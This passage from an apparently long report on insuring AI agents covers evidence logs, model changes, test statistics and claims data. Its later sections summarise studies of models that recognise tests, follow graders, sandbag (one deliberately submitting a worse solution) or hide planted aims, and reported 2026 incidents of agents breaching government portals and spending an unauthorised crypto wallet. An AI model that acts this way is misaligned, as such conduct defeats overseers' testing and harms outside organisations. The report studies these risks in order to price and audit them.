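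The policyholder usually controls the logs and could delete or alter them. AIUC-1 calls for activity records with suitable storage and access controls, but it makes it optional to keep full records of each step in an agent's work or to use logs that reveal tampering. An underwriter can partly make up for this by comparing the logs with records held by others. Refunds in the logs should match the company's bank statements, and the number of requests to the model should match the model provider's bill.

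Even complete logs don't show which answers were wrong, so someone has to review a sample of conversations to estimate how many mistakes the agent made. Logs also matter after a loss. To find out whether the foundation model or the company's own software caused a failure, Trout and colleagues suggest running the logged inputs through the model on its own. This works only if the provider still offers the model version the agent was using.

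### Which agent does the certificate describe?

A test result applies to one combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Suppose a company certifies a service agent in January. In March, it gives the agent a tool for issuing refunds, and in May, the provider updates the underlying model. The agent still has the same name and certificate, but it can now cause losses it couldn't cause in January, and its error rate may have changed.

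AIUC lists many changes that could invalidate an earlier assessment. They include changes to the model, instructions and tools, as well as new data sources, a longer memory, weaker human oversight, a different group of customers and a higher transaction limit. Some of these don't change the software. For example, an agent that performed well for a company's existing customers may do worse after the company expands into a new country.

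An underwriter can compare a company's current instructions, tools and permissions line by line with those the tester examined. The underwriter can't check a rented model this way, because the company can see the version name that the provider reports but can't inspect the weights to confirm that nothing has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

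A delay could be expensive for the hypothetical lender, whose agent handles 25,000 conversations a quarter. If a model update the day after a quarterly test raises the rate of serious mistakes from 0.5% to 1.5%, the agent will make about 375 of them before the next test instead of 125. On the earlier assumptions about claims, the extra 250 mistakes add $3,000 to the expected loss, which is half of what the underwriter expected for the entire year.

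### Ways to keep the evidence current

Retesting is already in use. The quarterly tests under AIUC-1 limit how long a change can go unnoticed, and Harbor promises a new assessment after every change. Testing after each change catches more than testing on fixed dates, but only if the insurer learns about the change.

AIUC-1 requires a company to decide which changes need approval, name a person responsible for each kind of change and keep a record. The changes that need approval should include the choice of model, important changes to the main instructions, and the addition or removal of safeguards. The rule doesn't require the company to notify an insurer, and the company can't block an update that its provider makes without asking.

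Several stronger remedies are still proposals. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major events and constant automated checks on settings. AIUC would limit most reassessments to the parts that a change affects. For example, a new payment tool would require new tests of tool calls, but not a new review of data-retention policy. AIUC also wants model providers to give consistent notice of changes, so a company could arrange a test before or soon after an update.

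Insurers could also get usage data from model providers. Cyber insurers already receive security data about their policyholders from cloud companies, and Trout and colleagues propose similar partnerships for AI. A provider could report which model version a customer is using, whether the customer has turned off the content filters, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests and which tools the agent calls. Summaries of the outputs could show that an agent insured for customer support has begun to give financial advice. The insurer would also get a direct measure of usage, which is an input to the pricing formula.

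These data would have gaps. If a company uses several providers or runs a model on its own servers, any one provider would see only part of its AI use. A provider can count an agent's payments but may not know which were mistakes. It would also be reporting on its own model, so the insurer would still have to trust what the provider says about the model's version.

### What can be checked, and how

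The table below sorts facts about a typical agent by the best evidence an underwriter can get today. Better records could provide stronger evidence for some of these facts. For example, tamper-evident logs would let an underwriter check whether a record is complete.

| Fact about the agent | Best available evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Directly checkable** | | |
| Tools and permissions | Current settings and code | Changes after the check |
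| Limits on payments or deletions | Code that enforces the limit, plus attempts to exceed it | Faults in that code |
| The company's own instructions and filters | Comparison with the tested version | How the model will respond to them |
| **Estimable by sampling** | | |
| Rate of mistakes in ordinary use | Realistic tests and reviewed conversations | Rare mistakes and new kinds of work |
| Resistance to known attacks | Red teaming | New attacks and the number of attackers |
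| Quality of human review | Logged approvals and corrections | Whether staff remain attentive |
| **Only attested** | | |
| Version of a rented model | The provider's label | Unannounced changes |
| The developer's tests for dangerous abilities | System card | Test conditions and omitted results |
| Completeness of ordinary logs | The company's statement, partly checked against outside records | Deleted or altered entries |
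| Planned use over the next year | Application form | New tasks, customers and tools |
| **Not verifiable at present** | | |
| Behaviour when the agent believes it is unobserved | None that is conclusive | Whether test results apply outside tests |
| Absence of serious deception by the model developer | None until Level 4 audits are feasible | Problems that the developer has hidden |
| Behaviour of a model version not yet released | None until someone can test it | The failure rate for the rest of the policy |

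## How rare a failure can testing rule out, and would claims data do better?

A realistic test measures common mistakes well, but it will probably miss a costly failure that happens once in a million conversations. A test of 5,000 conversations has a 0.5% chance of including one such failure, while an agent that handles 10 million conversations a year would have about ten. Claims data cover many more conversations than any test, but they record only some of the failures.

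### The rule of three

If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

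After 5,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%, so the agent could still fail up to 6,000 times in 10 million conversations. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one test fails, the number needed for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7 million.

An agent has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails exactly once in a million conversations has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28 million.

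The rule also requires tests that are independent and representative. If a tester produces 5,000 conversations by rewording 500 scripts, and the agent's success depends mainly on the script, the tester has only about 500 independent tests and the bound is 0.6%. Representative tests contain the same mix of requests as actual use. A company with an agent already in use can draw them from its logs, but a company that has not launched has to guess the mix.

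An underwriter should base a price on the average failure rate, not on the 95% bound, which is pessimistic. With the uniform prior used earlier for the performance warranty, the average after 5,000 clean tests is 0.02%, a third of the bound. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, it is 0.01%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, points out that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. It also warns that cautious assumptions can cause problems in later calculations. For example, if an underwriter applies the uniform prior separately to 14 kinds of failure and adds up the averages, the total is 0.28%. That makes the expected loss 14 times as high as applying the prior once to failures of any kind, even though the tests are the same. The paper recommends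 a prior based on all the available information, which for an agent might include results from similar agents.

### Results from software engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants reached the limits of testing decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a period without failures. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is:

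t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running as long again before it fails. Regulators often ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from an airliner's critical systems. An observer would need to see such a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before giving it even odds of running a billion more.

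The formula also applies to conversations. An agent that passes 5,000 tests and then handles 100,000 conversations a year has an even chance of failing within 18 days and only a 5% chance of going a year without failure. To raise that 5% to 95%, it would first have to pass 1.9 million tests. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic, but most of that optimism would come from the prior belief rather than the test.

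Fixing the faults that testing finds improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause one. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so even if the vendor has fixed all 40 problems a tester found, an underwriter still needs a failure-free test of the repaired version.

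In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such tests would take. For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years. They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run ten a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days.

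AI agents are closer to this exception than flight software is. If a simulated conversation takes two minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent can complete 3 million in about four days. At 10 cents each, they would cost $300,000, more than 30 times the lender's $9,000 premium in the earlier example. Checking each conversation for failures would take people another 250,000 hours, at five minutes apiece. A second model can do most of that work, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, people have 3,000 false alarms to check. If it misses half of the real failures, the tester needs 6 million conversations instead of 3 million. Such a test might be affordable for an agent with a large premium, but probably not after every update.

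Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. An insurer could set a similar floor on the failure rate it assumes for an agent. The agent would need 30,000 tests without a failure to reach that floor, and further tests would not lower the premium.

### How many miles are enough?

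*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years, over which it would drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

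The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. So customers can supply the miles that a test fleet can't. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026. Human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance.

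Measuring the rate of ordinary crashes takes much less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the company's crash rate to within about 25%. Strigini, writing on the same mailing list and quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), endorsed RAND's conclusion but named its main assumption, that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A company that keeps changing its software while collecting mileage data only partly meets that assumption, as does an insurer that collects claims from frequently updated agents.

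### Estimating rarer failures from smaller samples

Several methods try to improve on the rule of three by using more information from each test than whether it passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The main assumption is that test questions come from the same population as questions in actual use.

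Other methods make failures more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model until it often produces the failure, then weight each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This precision could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but it isn't enough to set a premium on its own.

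The two models they tested were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular words. Each estimate also applies to one fixed input, whereas an insured agent receives millions of different ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They use signals from inside it to repeatedly move testing effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Both methods require internal access, which a company that rents its model usually can't provide.

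### Why the formula fails for red teaming

Red teamers choose cases because they are hard, so their results don't fit the rule of three. If an agent resists 200 out of 200 attacks, the 1.5% bound applies at most to similar attacks. The agent's failure rate in ordinary conversations may be above or below 1.5%.

Software that survives hard cases may still fail on easy ones. An agent might resist an elaborate attack and then refund the wrong customer because two people have the same name. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures come from specific combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. They regard stress testing of software more as a way to find bugs than as a way to measure reliability.

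Red-team results can contribute to a failure rate if the underwriter knows how common attacks are. The overall rate is a weighted sum:

Failure rate in use = (share of ordinary conversations × their failure rate) + (share of attacks × their success rate)

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. A representative test of 5,000 conversations would have only about a 40% chance of including any attacks, so it gives almost no information about them. If the 200 failed attacks were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, their 1.5% bound would limit successful attacks to 1.5 per million conversations, a much tighter limit than the representative test can provide.

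But real attackers don't choose their methods at random. If one of them finds a message that works, others can copy it, so the share of attacks can rise and most of the next 1,000 attacks may succeed. The weighted sum is therefore more reliable for accidental hard cases, such as customers with poor English or incomplete records, than for deliberate attacks.

Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures may find one so rare that it would never happen in practice, or may miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. An underwriter who raised the premium for every successful attack would overcharge the companies with the most thorough testers.

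### Does red teaming put a ceiling on losses?

Trout and colleagues use red teaming only to estimate severity. They argue that it "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution", and that an agent that won't leak sensitive customer data or make unauthorised payments under sustained attack has a "meaningfully truncated tail risk". They compare red teaming to crash tests for cars.

If testers extract a database of 50,000 customers, the worst possible loss is at least that large. A failed attack doesn't set an upper bound, because another team might succeed with more time or a method that nobody has invented yet. Testers also look only for losses they have thought of. A team that spends a month trying to steal data may never check whether the agent could cancel every customer's insurance.

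A failed search does make a large loss less likely. Suppose an underwriter thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker could reach the customer database, and that a red team would find the route 70% of the time if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes's theorem gives:

(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = 7%

If there is a 10% chance each year that a real attacker would use the route, and the theft would cost $5 million, the search reduces the expected annual loss from $100,000 to about $35,000. That justifies a large discount, but the worst case is still $5 million. The chance of that loss is 0.7% a year, more than 1 in 200, so an insurer with only this policy would still need capital for the full amount.

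The result depends on the 70%, which is hard to estimate. A tester could plant several weaknesses in a copy of the agent and count how many the red team finds. This would show how well the team finds weaknesses like these, but real ones may be harder to find.

Trout and colleagues also describe red teaming more cautiously, and accurately, as a way to find out how badly a system fails under a given level of pressure. The underwriter then has to judge whether real attackers will apply more pressure than the testers did. A limit built into the software is better evidence of the maximum loss, if it covers the total as well as each action. If an agent can refund at most EUR 100 at a time but has no daily limit, 100,000 fraudulent refunds would still cost EUR 10 million.

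### A billion interactions a year

Claims data come from a much larger sample than tests do. A hundred insured agents that each handle 10 million interactions a year would together handle a billion, over 300 times the 3 million tests needed to exclude a one-in-a-million failure. A failure at that rate would happen about 1,000 times a year. If half of those failures led to claims, the insurer could estimate claim frequency to within about 9% from the 500 claims, while a test of 5,000 interactions would almost certainly miss the failure.

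But claims arrive late, whereas a test can find a failure before it causes a loss. If a customer takes three months to notice a loss, trace it to the agent and file a claim, about 125 insured losses will have happened before the insurer sees the first claim. At $60,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million.

Most failures also never lead to a claim. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to the agent and decide that a claim is worth the trouble. A clean claims record is therefore equivalent to a smaller number of clean tests:

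Equivalent tests = interactions × share of failures that lead to a claim

The table applies this to a year without claims. The shares are invented, except that the first comes from the earlier lender example.

| Kind of failure | Share that leads to a claim | One agent, 10 million interactions | 100 agents, a billion interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted repayment | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 tests | 200,000 tests |
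| One customer's data sent to another | 1 in 100 | 100,000 tests | 10 million tests |
| Deleted production database | 1 in 2 | 5 million tests | 500 million tests |

Claims are generally better evidence for failures that are rare, expensive and obvious, while tests are better for frequent mistakes that people overlook or tolerate. A test with 5,000 cases is more informative about a single agent's misquoted repayments than a year of its claims, but a year of claims is more informative about deleted databases than any test a company is likely to run.

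### What a pooled claims record leaves out

The last column of the table describes the average of 100 agents. Suppose the insurer expects three claims a year across the group. All three could come from one badly designed agent whose claim rate is 100 times the average. The insurer would then learn little about that agent from a year without claims across the group, because the agent's record covers only 10 million interactions. Testing that agent could reveal its higher claim rate.

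A billion interactions is also a small sample when an insurer counts policies instead. If a hundred policies go a year without a claim, the insurer can conclude only that the average claim frequency is probably below 3% per policy per year.

Frequent updates leave even less usable claims data. If each agent gets a new model every three months, only a quarter of the year's interactions involve the current version, and claims from those interactions are the least likely to have arrived. Agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes, so a billion interactions may amount to far fewer than a billion independent trials.

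Other fields adjust for missing reports. Kalra and Paddock raised the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles to account for unreported crashes. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the number of reported cases multiplied by up to ten. An insurer could adjust its claim counts in the same way, although the right multiplier for misquoted repayments would differ from the one for deleted databases.

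When a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, regulators face a choice much like the insurer's. They can estimate its frequency from the trials, which are small but well monitored, or from doctors' reports, which cover far more patients but miss many cases. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance is to classify the frequency by applying the rule of three to the trial data, rather than by using the reporting rate. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 3,000 trial patients had no cases, the rule gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in 100,000. That may be acceptable on a warning label, but an insurer that priced this way would lose customers to competitors with better estimates.

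Insurers also have less need than regulators to count every failure, because they pay only for failures that lead to claims. Claims directly measure how many failures turn into losses and how large those losses are, both of which the underwriter of the lender's agent had to guess. Unreported failures still matter for future prices, since a change in the law or a successful lawsuit could lead many more customers to claim.

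### Updating a test result with claims

An insurer can use a test to set the first price and claims to correct it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. The insurer describes its initial belief about the claim rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After x claims in t units of use, the estimate becomes:

New estimate = (a + x) ÷ (b + t)

This is the credibility formula in another form, with the test supplying the "other information".

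In the lender example, the test and the underwriter's judgement together gave one claim per million conversations. Setting a = 1 and b = 1 million conversations gives the same estimate with a wide margin. The 90% range runs from about 0.05 to 3 claims per million, roughly as wide as the underwriter's doubt about how many mistakes lead to claims. Suppose the insurer covers 40 similar lenders, whose agents handle 4 million conversations in the first year. If the average cost of a claim and the other factors stay the same, the lender's $9,000 premium changes as follows:

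| Claims from 4 million conversations | New estimate per million | New premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | $1,800 |
| 1 | 0.4 | $3,600 |
| 4 | 1.0 | $9,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 | $19,800 |

The lender's own record has much less effect. Its agent handles only 100,000 conversations a year, so a year without a claim would reduce the premium to about $8,200 if the insurer used that record alone. The larger changes in the table require 40 similar agents, and test results can help the insurer decide which agents belong in the group.

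If the insurer were more confident in its first estimate, it might set a = 10 and b = 10 million. A year with no claims from any of the 40 agents would then reduce the premium only to about $6,400. That much confidence would be hard to justify, because the test measured the rate of mistakes but not the share of mistakes that lead to claims.

The insurer also has to allow for late claims. If it expects that only half of the year's claims have arrived, it can count the 4 million conversations as 2 million. One claim then gives an estimate of 0.67 per million instead of 0.4.

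Claims from an old model version can still help an insurer estimate claims for a new one. With 0.4 claims per million conversations and a serious-mistake rate of 0.5%, about one serious mistake in 12,500 led to a claim. That share depends on customers, contracts and courts, which usually change more slowly than software. If a test of the new version finds serious mistakes in 1% of conversations, the insurer can use the same share to estimate 0.8 claims per million. This works as long as the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes. If the lender also lets its agent approve loans, the insurer will have no claims from which to estimate how often a wrongly approved loan leads to a loss.

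## Can tests or claims reveal an agent that behaves differently when tested?

A tester who runs enough realistic cases will eventually see a rare failure, but may miss a strategic one because the test changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test can pass its tests and still fail often in use. Claims come from real use, so they avoid this distortion.

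### How recognising a test distorts the result

Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and never fails in those. In the remaining tests, and in all real use, it fails once in 100 conversations. Its failure rate in tests is:

(1 − 0.99) × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If an agent fails 0.01% of the time in tests but 1% of the time in use, the chance that it passes 5,000 tests without a failure is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate, but the rate in use is about 17 times as high. The hypothetical lender's agent would fail 1,000 times a year. On the earlier assumptions, an insurer relying on the clean test and a uniform prior would charge about $360, when the correct premium is $18,000.

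More tests of the same kind help little. A test of 50,000 conversations would almost certainly include at least one failure, so the underwriter would learn that the agent can fail. But it would include only about five failures, so the measured rate would still be 100 times too low, and the larger sample would mainly make the underwriter more confident in that rate.

More realistic tests help much more, because the agent recognises fewer of them:

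| Share of tests the agent recognises | Failure rate in tests | Chance that 5,000 tests are clean | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | Almost zero | 300 |
| 50% | 0.5% | Almost zero | 600 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 61% | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 95% | 300,000 |

The recognition rate also determines how much clean test results should reassure an underwriter. Suppose the underwriter thinks that 1% of agents behave this way and that the rest almost never fail. By Bayes's theorem, 5,000 clean tests should lower that 1% estimate only to 0.6%. If these agents recognised 90% of tests instead of 99%, the estimate should fall below 0.01%.

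### How well can models tell a test from real use?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Nine frontier models were asked to distinguish the two in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic work. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one.

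*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether it came from a test suite or from a product in use. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors, and models released since may well do better still.

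A model can recognise more tests by becoming more suspicious of everything, so its AUC does not give the share of tests it recognises. If the scores for tests and for real use followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.89 would have to mistake about 72% of real conversations for tests to recognise 99% of tests. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then fail in 0.01% of tests and 0.28% of real conversations. At an AUC of 0.95, it would mistake half of real conversations for tests and fail in 0.5% of all real conversations. The true failure rate would be 28 times the measured one at the lower AUC and 50 times at the higher. Both are less than the 100 times in the example, but a premium based on the measured rate would still be far too low.

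These measurements only give bounds on how often models notice they are being tested. Li and colleagues asked the models outright and treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Written reasoning gives a lower bound. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice.

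The scores partly measure writing style. Every model judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most natural, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. To find out how recognisable a test is, a tester should therefore compare it with real conversations from the same model family. An underwriter could ask for that comparison along with the failure rate.

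An agent's recognition that it is being tested affects the price of insurance only if the agent then acts differently. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals that represent awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it takes its surroundings for a simulation and so expects no consequences. The test would then overstate the risk.

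### Models that follow the grader

An agent can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards what they want, nobody can tell from the results which of the two the model has learned.

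In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

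A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The models had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the product OpenAI sold. But the gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, and Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning.

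This makes the scoring of a test as important to an insurer as the choice of cases. Suppose a customer-service agent passes a test whenever it closes a complaint. An agent that acts to satisfy the grader may close complaints without resolving them, and the test result will look good and the premium will seem adequate until customers start to sue.

The same paper cites similar findings from recent system cards and tests. During a test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Someone reading only the transcripts would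 have missed those cases.

Even complete written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Late in this kind of training, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning about graders was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions other cases in which models described their successors as future versions of themselves. These reports make strategic behaviour harder to dismiss as hypothetical, but they don't provide a rate that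 an underwriter could use to set a price.

### Audits for hidden aims

Researchers test audits by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams audit such a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the planted objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

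*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a much larger scale, using 56 models built from 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, which required no access to the audited model's internals.

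Tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best external ones, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The auditor often failed to use a tool or couldn't separate useful signals from noise, so internal access helps only if the auditor can interpret the results. The training data that Marks's teams had may have been easier to interpret than internal activity. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but its advantage over chat largely disappeared when models had learned the behaviour from examples and had received the stronger training against confession.

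Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test, which could lead an underwriter to underestimate what an agent can do. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. A second team spent 160 hours examining them and classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers, partly because the first team had given them odd but harmless behaviors. In another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

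Training removed sandbagging more reliably than auditors could detect it. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Anthropic had better results with models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified them all correctly. The automated auditor's summary and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured this evidence.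 An underwriter who receives only a summary of an audit could therefore miss sabotage.

| Study | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Queries only | The one team failed |
| | Weights and training data | All three teams succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| | Best external tools | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| | Internal tools | Below 51.6% |
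| Taylor and colleagues | Queries and internal probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated summary and scores | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| | A human reading transcripts as well | 3 of 3, with no false accusations |

Suppose 1% of agents have a hidden aim, and an audit detects 58% of them but also flags 10% of harmless agents (the 10% is an invented figure). An agent that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of having a hidden aim. An insurer that declined every flagged agent would turn away about 17 harmless agents for each one with a hidden aim. An audit like this justifies only a modest change in price, though it may give good reasons for a closer look.

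The success rates may also be too optimistic for an agent that recognises audits. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide their aims or to notice tests, and they name both as future work. In one of their transcripts, a saboteur received an unauthorised request to release another model. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was a test and whether refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then refused, so a test that scored only actions would have recorded a pass.

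### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real incidents in 2026 that show how long harmful conduct can go unnoticed, even inside the companies with the most access. By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task.

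The best-documented delay involves the Australian Medicare statistics portal, which an OpenAI agent broke into on 19 June while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency had not detected the breach on its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

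Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

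| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| OpenAI agents' edits to a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | By 12 August |
| Use of the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September |

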